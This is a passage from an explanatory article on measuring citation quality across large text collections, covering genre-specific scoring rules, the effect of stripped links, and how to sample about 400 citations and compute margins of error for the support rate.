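The "not applicable" answer matters because many good documents have no citations. If a classifier flags one sentence in a short story, perhaps a remark about a real battle, the reference need score is 1 ÷ (0 + 1) = 1.00, the worst possible. If it flags nothing, the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Baigutanova and colleagues warn that their program may not work well outside Wikipedia.

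A program should therefore identify the genre before it scores anything. Idahl and colleagues' models can do part of this, since their labels include "creative", "news report" and "opinion editorial", and a document can have more than one. Each genre then needs its own rule:

| Material | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|
| Fiction | Don't score it |
| Personal essay | Exempt the writer's own experiences, but not general claims drawn from them |
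| News report | Count a named speaker or document as a source, separately from links |
| Encyclopedia article or research paper | Expect a citation for each claim that needs one |
| Page with its links removed | Report citations as "unknown" |

Under the rule for news, naming Dr Ortiz is enough to attribute her remark, but a reader who wants to confirm the quotation may have to contact her. The profile should therefore list named speakers separately.

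Removing the links from a page can make its score much worse, even if the text stays the same. Collections of web text often keep only the words, so footnote markers and links may disappear. The article with 40 cited sentences would then have none, and its score would rise from 0.20 to 1.00 as long as the classifier flagged anything. People who build these collections should record whether they kept the links, and scorers shouldn't treat missing links as missing evidence.

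Leaving out an item that doesn't fit is clearer than replacing it with a different one. *Assessing Guideline Knowledge Alignment of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* used DISCERN on chatbots that nobody had told to give references, so the physicians who rated the answers scored the items about sources on how well the content matched a medical guideline. It was fair not to penalise the chatbots, but those items then measured accuracy, and the totals are no longer comparable with other DISCERN scores.

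### Sampling a large collection

Nobody can open every source cited in a collection of a million documents, but a program can read every document. Idahl and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model annotates a million documents in about ten hours on one modern graphics processor. A practical plan is to score every document from its text and estimate the support rate from a random sample of citations:

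1. Label each document's genre and record whether its links survived.
2. Count the citations, the claims that need one and the types of evidence.
3. List every citation in the collection and draw from the list at random until people have checked 400.
4. Report the support rate with its margin of error, along with the share of drawn citations that nobody could check.

For a random sample, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

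margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the measured rate and n is the number of citations checked. With 400 citations the margin is largest when p is 0.5, at 4.9 percentage points. If 8 per cent of the sample had no support, it would be 2.7 points. Checking 100 citations gives a margin of up to 9.8 points, and halving the margin for 400 takes 1,600. The size of the collection hardly matters, so 400 is as good for ten million documents as for ten thousand.

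Unavailable sources add work. If 40 per cent of them can't be opened, as in Wikimedia's trial, someone has to draw about 670 citations to check 400. The result covers only the sources that could be opened, and a larger sample won't fix that.

Checking ten citations in each of 40 documents is easier than checking 400 spread across the collection, but the estimate is less precise if bad citations cluster in certain documents. If citations in the same document have a correlation of 0.2, the margin of error grows from about 5 percentage points to 8.

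People should make the final judgements in the sample. If 8 per cent of a collection's citations were faulty, the hypothetical checker from the previous section would flag about 16 per cent. The margin of error covers only random variation from sampling, so it would not reflect this bias. At ten minutes per citation, 400 human checks take about 67 hours, which is manageable for most projects that handle millions of documents.

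The sample can also test whether the text scores predict citation support, by comparing the support rates of 200 citations from documents with good scores and 200 from documents with poor ones. The margin of error on the difference is up to about 10 percentage points, so this would reveal only a large gap. If there is no clear gap, the text score may still be a good guide to missing citations, but nobody should use it to predict whether the existing ones are sound.

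Anyone who filters a collection by the text scores should draw the sample from the documents that remain. A filter that selects for citations will also keep documents whose citations are invented or irrelevant, so filtering may lower the support rate.
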